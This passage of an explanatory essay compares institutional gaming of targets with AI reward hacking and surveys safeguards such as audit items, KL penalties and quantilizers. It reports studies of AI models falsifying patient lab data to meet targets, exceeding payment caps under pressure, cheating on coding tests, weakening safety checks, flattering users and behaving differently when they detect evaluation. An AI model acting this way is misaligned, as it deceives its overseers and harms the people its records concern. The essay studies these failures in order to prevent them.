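| Markers moved without benefit | Logged meetings rise, but people have no more close friends | Moderate for friendship, low for blood pressure |
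| Altered records | Independent checks find false readings or invented meetings | Low without knowing the system |

Researchers have found the coaching gap in Kentucky, in Texas and across most of the United States, and something similar in models trained on medical rubrics. The gap's size varied widely, so the record lets us predict that it will open but not how wide it will be.

Bunching should be sharpest where the system can control the measure most precisely. It can arrange a fourth meeting and then stop, but no tutor can make a pupil score exactly 61, so a spike at four meetings would be the clearest sign. As with the four-hour target, the spike alone would not show that anyone was worse off.

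The treatment of hard cases is less predictable because the system changes which resources are scarce. A teacher in Chicago who helped one pupil had less time for another, whereas an AI tutor can teach all 1,000 at once. Nurses' time is still limited, so neglect should appear first in home visits. But weak pupils could also lose out, because raising a pupil's mark from 20 to 40 doesn't change the pass rate, so training on the pass rate gives the system no information about which lessons helped. It would spend as many hours with weak pupils as with the others but get better only at teaching pupils with marks near 60.

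The prediction about unlisted goods comes more from theory than from evidence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that goods compete for shared resources and that optimization goes very far. Institutions provide few tests of the prediction, since people seldom collect figures on goods they have left off the list. The council could test it by choosing twenty unlisted goods now and measuring them before the system starts.

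Improving the health figure without gaming it would probably be worthwhile, given the results of the SPRINT trial. There is no comparable evidence that logged meetings produce friendships, and the system could fill the log by seating people who dislike each other at the same table.

False records are the hardest to predict. Investigators found signs of them far more often at England's ambulance services than in Chicago's classrooms, and AI systems vary even more. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule would help them reach a performance target. In one, a model had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. The other 25 had a lab result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. One model called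 these results data entry errors without evidence and overwrote all 25.

Of the 12 models in the benchmark's updated results, Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs, Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8% of its runs, and most of the others did so in between 16% and 44%. Li and colleagues built the scenarios to tempt the models, so these rates don't estimate how often models would break the rules in a real town. They do suggest that the choice of model matters more than anything the council can learn from the history of schools and hospitals.

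### Gaming without a motive

The analogy between a head teacher who changes pupils' answers and an AI system might seem to fail, because the teacher may be trying to keep a job and the AI system has none.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training can produce gaming anyway. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to high-scoring behavior. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests, and a few of the tests are wrong. A model that only tries to write correct code will fail those few and score lower than a model that does whatever passes the tests, so training favors the second model. Mallen and Shlegeris allow that a trained model might instead end up with a patchwork of habits that scores just as well as seeking reward. Its behavior outside training would then depend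 on those habits.

A ministry could get a similar result by closing the lowest-scoring schools every year and copying the methods of the rest without asking how they worked. Gaming would spread even if no head teacher intended it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) applies the same reasoning to real regulations. It argues that a model trained by reinforcement learning exploits gaps in them, without being told to, because doing so raises its reward.

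Models also respond to pressure in their instructions, somewhat as officials do. *EAIR* (2026) describes a simulated business in which teams of AI agents dealt with customers and could pay them compensation, capped at $40 a quarter. The researchers ran ten models under mild pressure to meet a service target and under strong pressure, which included warnings from a manager. Average payments rose from $62.83 to $71.96, while the success rate for the service target stayed at 7.3%. In 47 of the 60 runs, the agents exceeded the cap by making several payments, each within an individual agent's limit. The strong-pressure version changed the wording, the stated consequences and the warnings together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

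A numerical goal does not always lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents ran competing coffee businesses with instructions to maximize net income. When they had no fixed target to meet, none colluded with its rival or even messaged it.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses criminological theories of human rule-breaking as a source of hypotheses about reward hacking, without claiming that machines are offenders. The institutional record can be used in the same way. Researchers can learn from what happened in Chicago or Wiltshire what to look for in an AI system, but only experiments on the system can show whether it is there.

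### One system instead of many officials

Chicago had thousands of teachers, and each one who cheated had to decide to do it. The town has a single system, so if training teaches it the trick of repeating blood pressure readings, it can use that trick on every patient the next day. It can also combine methods that institutions usually keep in separate departments, such as by booking a social event for the evening before an exam because the friendship figure is easier to raise that week.

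Inspectors learned what unaltered response times look like from ambulance services that recorded them honestly. If one AI system keeps all of a town's records, and other towns use copies of it, investigators may have no normal records for comparison.

On the other hand, a council could test the AI system in a thousand simulated schools before using it, and repeat the test after every round of training, which it can't do with a head teacher.

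An AI system can explain what a blood pressure target is for, as most of the officials could, but knowing a measure's purpose doesn't prevent gaming. England's ambulance staff knew that saving a patient they reached just after eight minutes was not a failure, yet some services altered the recorded times. Li and colleagues similarly found that AI models often judged their own actions unethical when asked afterward. Knowing the purpose may still make instructions more effective.

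### The case that stronger optimization widens the gap

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that Goodhart effects matter more the more powerfully a measure is optimized, which makes them especially critical for AI. Two papers from 2026 try to prove versions of this claim.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks to an AI system. The system divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluator scores only some of them. The system's behavior depends partly on the score and partly on the real goal, which it partly absorbed in training. Wang and Huang prove that the system will put too little effort into whatever the evaluator does not score.

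If two goods are equally valuable, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split of effort is 50–50. Suppose the evaluator scores only one of them. If the score drives half of the system's behavior, 80% of its effort goes to the scored good. If the score drives a tenth of its behavior, 55% does.

The theorem proves that some value is lost, but the loss may be small. In the 80–20 case, total value is about 5% below the ideal. More capability doesn't make things worse in this example, because a system with twice as much effort available would produce more of both goods.

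Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows with the number of tools a system has. An evaluator has to ask whether the system uses each tool properly and whether it combines each pair properly. If every pair matters, ten tools raise 55 questions and 100 tools raise 5,050. An evaluator who can run three checks per tool covers 55% of the questions with ten tools and 6% with 100. This is a good reason to worry about a system that runs a town's schools, clinics and social calendar together. But the count weights all questions equally, and most of the 5,050 may hardly matter.

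They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to weaken the evaluation itself by producing work that is harder to judge. They call this the Campbell regime and acknowledge that the conjecture is unproved.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more alarming argument about very capable agents with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, such as the town's score. Suppose such an agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and passed safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent could not do this because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

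They prove that a safe objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people value. This minimum is the product of two quantities. The first is large when optimizing an arbitrary objective would turn out very badly. The second is large when even a capable agent could rarely bring about any particular outcome, because the objective then has to cover many alternatives.

How demanding this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose true value runs from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. If no single outcome can be achieved with a probability above one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger, since describing one outcome in full might take terabytes.

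The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argues that the difficulty remains. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people care about, and much of it applies to situations nobody has described.

Maier and colleagues add that even a perfect objective would not be enough. Developers train with limited data and computing power, so the model never satisfies its objective exactly, and it may behave differently in situations unlike those in training. A system that works in a town for years will create such situations itself, because people change their habits in response to it.

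More optimization doesn't necessarily do harm. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: under mild conditions, optimizing some imperfect objective to a limited degree improves on the starting point. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, goes further and argues that values fit for almost unlimited optimization are the wrong standard. If the council never builds an all-powerful optimizer, it doesn't need an objective that would be safe for one to pursue.

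### The case that capable systems need crude measures less

Institutions use crude numbers because careful judgment is expensive, and AI could greatly reduce the cost. A council, for example, counts blood pressure readings partly because it cannot examine 20,000 adults in depth every month. A capable AI system might come close to doing so. In a school, it could talk to a pupil for an hour about fractions, follow up every confused answer and judge what the pupil understands. It would not need a pass mark, and it could count a pupil who went from knowing very little to knowing a bit more as a success.

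*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their intentions and values to a computer in ordinary words, which they could not do ten years ago. A computer could not have followed an instruction like "help people make friends, and don't bother with the log" back then. If the paper is right, arguments from the time when programmers had to write every goal as a formula should be reconsidered.

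In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers who found light-tailed errors in reward models, argues on empirical grounds that models have become better at following their developers' intentions as developers have applied more reinforcement learning. He adds that each release seems to hack rewards less. The older theory predicts that more reinforcement learning should make models pursue the reward at the expense of what people want. He cites an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader under pressure almost never traded illegally when its instructions strongly discouraged it.

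The evidence since then is mixed. A commenter on the post pointed to Anthropic's own report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when it was instructed to report such problems. Garriga-Alonso later added that a footnote in the post was naive, "perhaps like the rest". Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors and found that rule-breaking rose in four product families and fell in five. They had also instructed the models to respect ethical and legal limits, so asking a system to serve the good does not reliably work under pressure. Claude Opus 4.7's record shows that some systems do much better than others.

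Anthropic relies partly on its Claude models' judgment. It replaced a simple list of principles for them with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains the reasons for those principles. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". But *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that judgment, while it adapts to new situations, is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than rules.

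That is awkward for the council, which chose numbers so that outsiders could check whether the system was working. If the system reports, without a figure, that a widow has better friendships than last year, the council has to trust the report or find another judge.

Capable AI systems can judge many goods better than a pass mark does, and arguments based on older, cruder objectives are now somewhat weaker. But whether a system acts on its judgment depends on what its training rewarded. If training rewarded the recorded result rather than the good it was meant to measure, making the system more capable doesn't fix that.

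### Where the measure comes back

The council might reply that it asked for knowledge and never mentioned exam marks. Many people who want AI to promote human flourishing would say something similar. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, treats objective lists as one of several accounts of a good life that should together guide AI. It would be unfair to read that as a proposal to maximize test scores.

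The reply is correct about what the words mean. But a developer who wants to train a system on those words has to turn them into something a computer can use, and a measure can return at several points:

- **Writing examples.** The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data. If a developer generates many examples of good advice about friendship and keeps the best, somebody or something has to rate them.
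- **Giving rewards.** *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers never optimize the true goal directly. They use a stand-in built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks.
- **Choosing a version.** A developer with twenty trained versions releases the one that does best in tests, and some of its lead will be luck.
- **Renewing the contract.** After a year the council has to decide whether to keep the system, and it will look at some kind of evidence.

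An AI judge used in place of an exam is still a measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers' ratings of difficult work can correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress. Runs in which the AI cheats and exaggerates get less done but look better, and reviewers often miss the cheating unless they are told what to look for. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one coding benchmark. He concludes that AI systems need contact with real customers and real problems, because a system that improves only against tests may merely look better.

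In Wang and Huang's model, an accurate overall judgment would cause no distortion, because the true goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects of quality. They therefore seem wrong to argue that a single overall judgment is the worst kind of evaluation because it reduces all those aspects to one number. The danger comes from the judge's mistakes, which are harder to find in a single number because it doesn't show what the judge overlooked.

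Naming the goods is still useful. If a system's only goal has ever been the log, it makes no mistake by filling the log with unwanted meetings. If its instructions name friendship, people can point to the log and tell it that this is not what they meant. A measure also has less influence if the council only instructs a finished system and never trains it on the town's results. The record therefore suggests, with moderate confidence, a seventh prediction that a system given only the list of goods in its instructions will game the measures less than one trained on the score.

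### Targets based on what people want or approve

Instead of writing a list, the council could ask people how satisfied they are, or whether they approve of what the system does. Like the billionaire with the pill, a system can meet such a target by changing the person. It could persuade a lonely man that he prefers being alone, or become so agreeable that he stops wanting other people's company.

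Some evidence suggests this could happen by accident. Ruan and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Ibrahim and others in which people used more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those who used the more flattering ones became less satisfied with seeing people in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. If the town rewarded the system when people approved of its conversations, training could favor the same kind of flattery.

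A target for meetings with friends resists this failure, since persuading the man that he likes solitude would lower the figure. The system would have to inflate the count instead, by inventing meetings or including a chat at a bus stop. The council has a better chance of discovering that, because it can telephone the supposed friend. If the system has changed what the man wants, he will sincerely give the same answer when asked again.

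Satisfaction targets can also fail in both ways, because somebody has to record the answers. Frey and Gallus listed many ways for a government to distort a happiness survey without making anyone happier, and an AI system that ran the survey could use most of them.

But asking people provides a protection that the list lacks. Pupils who hate being drilled and adults who resent their compulsory coffee mornings will complain. A system judged on satisfaction has a reason to respond, but these complaints don't affect the council's three measures.

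The institutional record can't settle whether objective goods are better targets than happiness, because governments have rarely tied money or jobs to happiness, and so most of the known failures involve objective goods. The record does show that investigators exposed false claims about knowledge and health by using evidence from outside the system, such as a second exam, a retest under supervision, or a patient's file. That favors objective targets for those two goods. It gives much less support to an objective target for friendship, because the best witness is usually the person whose feelings the AI may have changed.

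## Safeguards and which failures they prevent

Before the town council rewards anyone for exam marks, blood pressure readings or logged meetings, it could ask a few devious people how they would improve each number without doing any good. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, calls this "pre-gaming". In one of his examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she counts questions toward the grade. Students then disrupt the lesson with pointless questions, which she would have foreseen with a few minutes of pre-gaming.

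Adding a rule against each trick also leaves people less freedom to do their work well. A school that pays teachers for hours in the classroom gives them less reason to plan lessons. If it then requires fixed hours of planning and of meetings with colleagues, teachers can no longer choose the mix of work that helps their pupils most.

Manheim treats the design of a measure as a trade-off between properties such as cost, speed, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption. For example, a secret formula is harder to game, but people may think it unfair and cannot learn from it what to improve. He also recommends weaker incentives in some cases, and no measure at all where gaming would do more harm than the incentive does good.

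### Test questions that coaching should not help with

A test-preparation book for the tenth-grade exam in Massachusetts advised pupils to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally had whole-number answers. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, use this example to explain how predictable tests encourage coaching. They propose adding audit items to the test, which cover the same subject but don't follow the test's predictable patterns. One such item might ask for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 2 and 3. Pupils would need to know the theorem to find the answer, √13, because neither memorized ratio fits this triangle.

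Audit items may be harder than the usual questions, so the change in the gap between the two scores matters more than its size. Suppose pupils get 60% of the usual questions and 50% of the audit items right in the test's first year. Three years later they get 80% and 55%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 25, which suggests that much of the 20-point rise on the usual questions is inflation.

Built-in audit items avoid several weaknesses of a separate audit such as NAEP, which tests only three grades and not every year. Pupils may also try less hard on a separate test they know has no consequences.

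It is difficult to decide when to add the audit items. If the state includes them from the start, it has a baseline from before any coaching, but it has to guess which patterns in the test teachers will exploit, and teachers can study the audit items too. If it waits two years, it can read the coaching books first, but it can no longer tell how much inflation has already occurred, only whether the gap is larger in some schools than in others. As a compromise, Koretz and Béguin suggest trying out several blocks of audit items in the first year and then using a different block each year.

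IES, the US Education Department's research agency, gave Koretz's team about $1.56 million to develop the idea, according to its *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011). *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades. In many of the comparisons, the gap was larger where earlier research predicts more coaching, such as in poorer schools and among pupils who had just missed the pass mark the year before. Other comparisons found no such difference. The method can therefore detect inflation, but a small gap does not yet show that a school's scores are free of it.

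Audit items do not show whether a school kept weak pupils away from the test or stopped teaching music. They are also politically difficult to introduce, because everyone from the teacher to the state's school chief benefits when scores rise, and audit items can only leave the reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller. Koretz and Béguin conclude that using audit items would require a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the results.

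A state could instead make the whole test unpredictable, but it would need a great many new questions and would lose the repeated ones that let it compare scores across years. Coaching can distort those comparisons too, because if it makes the repeated questions easier, the state will mistake its effect for learning.

### Paying by rank

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes paying teachers according to their pupils' ranks, which avoids the problem of comparing tests. The scheme ranks each pupil against pupils elsewhere who began the year at the same level. A teacher whose three pupils finish ahead of 70%, 40% and 60% of their comparison groups earns 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.7 points, and the bonus is proportional to this total.

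Only the pupils' ranking matters, so the ministry can change the test's questions and format every year. The scheme also has no pass mark, and a teacher earns as much when a weak pupil overtakes other weak pupils as when a strong pupil overtakes other strong ones.

However, ranks cannot show whether pupils as a whole are learning more, because the average rank would stay the same if every teacher improved equally. Barlevy and Neal therefore propose a separate test, with no rewards attached, to track national progress. They acknowledge that their scheme does not stop outright cheating or protect qualities the test leaves out, such as curiosity.

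The field trials have had mixed results. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) assigned 216 schools in western China to a control group or to one of three ways of judging mathematics teachers. Pay by rank raised achievement by about 0.15 standard deviations, with gains across the class, while paying for the class's average score or average improvement had no significant effect. However, the average effect of pay by rank was not statistically different from those of the other two schemes. Doubling the bonus made no significant difference. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* describes a version that paid more for progress by weak pupils and raised their scores by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for pupils overall.

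In Uganda, the government publishes each school's results in the primary leaving exam, and some head teachers push weak pupils out before they can take it. In *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2019) tested paying teachers by their pupils' rank in the grade before the exam, across 302 schools. They did not show teachers the tests or supply practice questions. Mathematics scores did not improve overall, but the share of pupils still attending the same school a year later rose from 56% to 60%. Only schools that had mathematics books saw this gain, with attendance there rising from 57% to 64%. The number of pupils who later passed the leaving exam did not increase.

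*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay by rank with a simpler scheme in 180 Tanzanian schools. The simpler scheme set pass marks for several skills, from recognizing numbers to multiplication, and paid more for skills that fewer pupils mastered. The table shows the gains after two years, in standard deviations, on the test that determined pay and on one that did not.

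| Scheme | Test with rewards | Test without rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by rank | 0.13 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Several pass marks | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Pupils at every starting level gained under both schemes, so spreading out the pass marks seems to have prevented the neglect of weak pupils seen in Chicago. The simpler scheme also cost less to run. The two tests had similar content, and Mbiti and colleagues think the gains were smaller on the unrewarded test because pupils tried less hard.

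None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether a new test each year prevents coaching from building up. Two earlier trials suggest that the choice of test matters. Gilligan and colleagues note that the gains from teacher bonuses in Kenya, which were based on a well-established national exam, seem to have come from test preparation, whereas bonuses based on new exams in India produced real learning.

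### Inspectors, extra measures and minimums

Inspectors can notice problems that a score doesn't measure, such as a frightened class or a timetable without music. In England, school inspectors arrive at short notice, and a school that fails faces sanctions. Iftikhar Hussain reported in 2015 that pupils' test scores rose after their school failed an inspection. The gains lasted after the pupils moved on to other schools, and he found no sign that the failed schools had gamed the tests.

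Inspection is expensive, and two inspectors may disagree about the same school. Their verdict can also become a target. Inspectors in England used to give each school a single overall grade, which the government abolished in 2024 after complaints about the pressure it created.

Using several measures reduces the role of luck. In the earlier example of an official who picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 health programs, half of a high score was error, so the winner scored 4.6 but was worth 2.3. If the official averages four trials with independent errors, only a fifth of a high score is error, so the winner scores about 3.6 and is worth about 2.9. The official picks a better program and overestimates it by about 0.7 instead of 2.3.

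Using several measures loses its benefit if they all share the same error. Manheim points out that testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat in all of them. Adding a measure can, however, protect a good that the existing ones omit. If a school's rating depends entirely on reading and arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of time spent on art reduces the pressure to abolish art lessons. But each added measure can also be gamed, and a teacher with thirty measures to satisfy may not know which to work on first.

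A minimum prevents large gains in one good from hiding a collapse in another. Suppose the town starts with 60% for knowledge, 70% for health and 50% for friendship, an average of 60%. The AI system changes these to 90%, 90% and 20%, which raises the average to about 67%. A rule that no good may fall below 45% would rule out that result. It would allow 80%, 80% and 45%, although friendship has declined. A minimum therefore limits the decline but doesn't prevent it, and the system has no reason to keep a good far above the minimum.

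The council could set each minimum at the present level, but then a small error in one survey might block a large real improvement in health. Ruan and colleagues would also require that no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, because a town's average can hold steady while its widows become lonelier. Both rules protect only goods that someone measures, so an unmeasured good could still decline.

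### Measuring without rewarding

Few people will bother to distort a number if nobody gains or loses by it. The council could collect and publish all three figures without using them to set anyone's pay or train the system. This would prevent most gaming, including kinds nobody had thought of.

Monitoring a measure without making it a target would also remove the incentive to improve. The Welsh ambulance service, which faced no public shaming, never met its eight-minute target. In England, some times were falsified, but most of the improvement was probably real. Monitoring alone makes most sense where the measure is weak or staff already want to do the right thing. It would suit friendship in the town, because the log is so easy to fill.

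### Why an audit measure wears out

An audit works because nobody has prepared for it. Suppose a school gains 10 points on the rewarded exam but only 4 on an audit test, and the ministry cancels the bonus of any school with a gap of more than 5 points. The school could coach less for the exam, or it could keep its bonus by coaching for the audit until its gain there reaches 5 points. The second option would raise the audit result without improving the pupils' understanding.

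The ministry has turned the gap into a target. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a Google training run with the same problem, in which an accidental penalty turned a model's written reasoning into a target and made that reasoning a less reliable audit. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), evidence that a test is valid when little depends on the result is not enough to justify using the test for accountability. The same caution applies to an audit once people learn that it matters.

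Keeping a measure secret only delays its failure. Manheim notes that people work out a hidden measure from who receives the rewards, so secrecy works best if the measure is used once and then replaced. Testing only a sample of pupils and changing the audit items also delay failure, though both make it harder to compare one year with the next.

An audit must affect some decision to be useful, but it need not have consequences for the people it checks. If the audit shows that only a third of a state's gain is real, the state can report the smaller figure and redesign its exam without changing any teacher's pay. Teachers then have little reason to prepare for the audit. State officials still have a reason to interfere with it, so someone else should run it.

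### Stopping early in AI training

An AI developer can use an audit to decide when to stop training. The model trains on a score that is easy to compute. From time to time, a better judge rates the model's answers, but the model doesn't train on those ratings. When the ratings stop rising, the developer stops training and keeps the version the judge rated highest.

Stopping this way would have helped in the medical experiments by Yang, Mahmoud and their colleagues. With a weak judge, the model's results on a better check peaked well before training ended and then got worse.

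Stopping early does not correct errors that the score and the check share. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge, they saw no signal to stop, even though judges ignoring the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

Without a good check, the developer has to guess how far to let the model move from its normal answers, and a cautious guess gives up much of the possible gain. In the formula from the 2022 OpenAI experiments, d(α − βd), that distance is d. Suppose α is 1 and the developer has to choose d without knowing whether β is 0.05 or 0.2.

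| Stopping point | True score if β is 0.05 | True score if β is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| d = 10 | 5 | −10 |

A developer who stops at 2.5 is safe in both cases but may give up more than half of the possible gain.

### Penalties for moving away from a trusted policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's behavior moves away from that of a trusted starting version. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model becomes more likely to give answers that the starting model would rarely give.

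In the 2022 OpenAI experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not measurably improve a model's true score at a given distance from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the proxy score are heavy-tailed.

A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model can fail to stop a model from exploiting scoring errors. Suppose the starting model gives a certain useless answer once in a billion times, and the scoring program mistakenly awards it 10,000 points. If training makes the model give that answer 1% of the time, its average score rises by 100 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. Generating two answers and keeping the better one produces a divergence of about 0.19, so the exploit receives a smaller penalty.

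Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argued in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) for the chi-squared divergence, which reacts much more strongly when something very rare becomes common. By that measure, keeping the better of two answers scores about 0.33 and the exploit scores about 100,000. They also compared the situations a system ends up in, not only its individual choices. In simulations that included the epidemic and insulin tasks described earlier, this approach generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty.

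Any penalty of this kind depends on the starting policy. If the clinic's nurses already repeat blood pressure readings until one is low enough, a system that starts from their habits incurs only a small penalty for doing the same. An excellent way to teach fractions would incur a large penalty because no teacher has tried it.

### Choosing at random among good options

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses randomly among high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It starts from a trusted source of options, such as the plans that careful officials might propose, ranks the options by score, and keeps the top fraction q. Each remaining option's chance of being picked is proportional to how likely the trusted source was to propose it.

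This limits the expected harm to 1/q times what it was under the trusted source, because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If q is 1%, for example, each plan in the top group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest can no longer be chosen. The bound holds for any kind of harm, even one that nobody has thought to measure.

Suppose officials might propose any of 10,000 plans with equal probability. One of them games the score well enough to rank first but would do £1 million of harm. The other plans are harmless, and their scores follow a normal distribution.

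| Rule | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm | Average score of the harmless plans it could pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top plan | Certain | £1,000,000 | None |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | £10,000 | 2.7 standard deviations above the mean |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 | 1.8 |
| Pick from all plans | 1 in 10,000 | £100 | 0 |

The quantilizer is safer but scores lower, because it will usually fail to choose the best harmless plan, which would score about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

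The bound is much less helpful against ordinary gaming. If 1% of officials would propose falsifying the records, and those plans score highest, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will always falsify them, which is the hundredfold increase in risk that the bound allows. Repeated choices also weaken the protection. Suppose a disaster requires three choices in a row, each of which an official would make 1% of the time. Officials would cause it one time in a million, but a system that picks from the top 1% at every step could cause it every time. Choosing among complete plans avoids this, although complete plans are harder to list and score.

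Hadi Khalaf and colleagues tested a related idea on language models in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Their method generates several answers and picks one at random, favoring those that score higher. By adjusting how strongly it favors them, they reduced the losses that come from always taking the highest-scoring answer. They needed some trustworthy scores to find the right setting, so the method still requires a good check, though it makes that check more useful.

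### Evaluations kept out of training

Developers also keep some tests out of training altogether so that models can't memorize the answers. This works less well if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

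A held-out test also loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a random error of 10 points, the top scorer will appear about 20 points better than it is. This happens even if nobody trains on the test. The developer can score the winner again on fresh questions, but these cost money and make it harder to compare the model with last year's.

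### Matching safeguards to failures

Most of these methods protect against one or two failures, so an institution or developer that fears several of them will need a combination.

| Safeguard | Helps prevent | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit items inside the test | Narrow coaching | Excluded pupils, neglected subjects | New questions, political resistance |
| Pay by rank on new tests | Coaching, neglect of weak pupils, effort bunched at a pass mark | Cheating, unlisted goods | No record of overall progress without a second test |
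| Inspection by people | Altered records, neglect that scores do not show | Staged visits, inspectors' mistakes | Expense, inconsistent verdicts |
| Several measures | Lucky winners, neglect of newly listed goods | Any trick that raises all the measures | Complexity |
| Minimum levels | Collapse of a listed good | Decline to the minimum, unlisted goods | Some worthwhile gains blocked |
| Monitoring without rewards | Most gaming | Poor performance | Weak incentives |
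| Stopping training early | Decline after the true score peaks | Errors shared by the score and the check | Possible gains given up |
| Penalty for departure | Strange behavior that scores well | Bad habits in the starting policy, and rare huge errors if the penalty uses KL divergence | Less room for better methods |
| Random choice among good options | Rare harmful plans that score highest | Common gaming, harm that builds up over many choices | Lower scores |
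| Held-out evaluations | Memorized answers | Models that recognize tests, winners picked by luck | Fresh questions, weaker comparisons over time |
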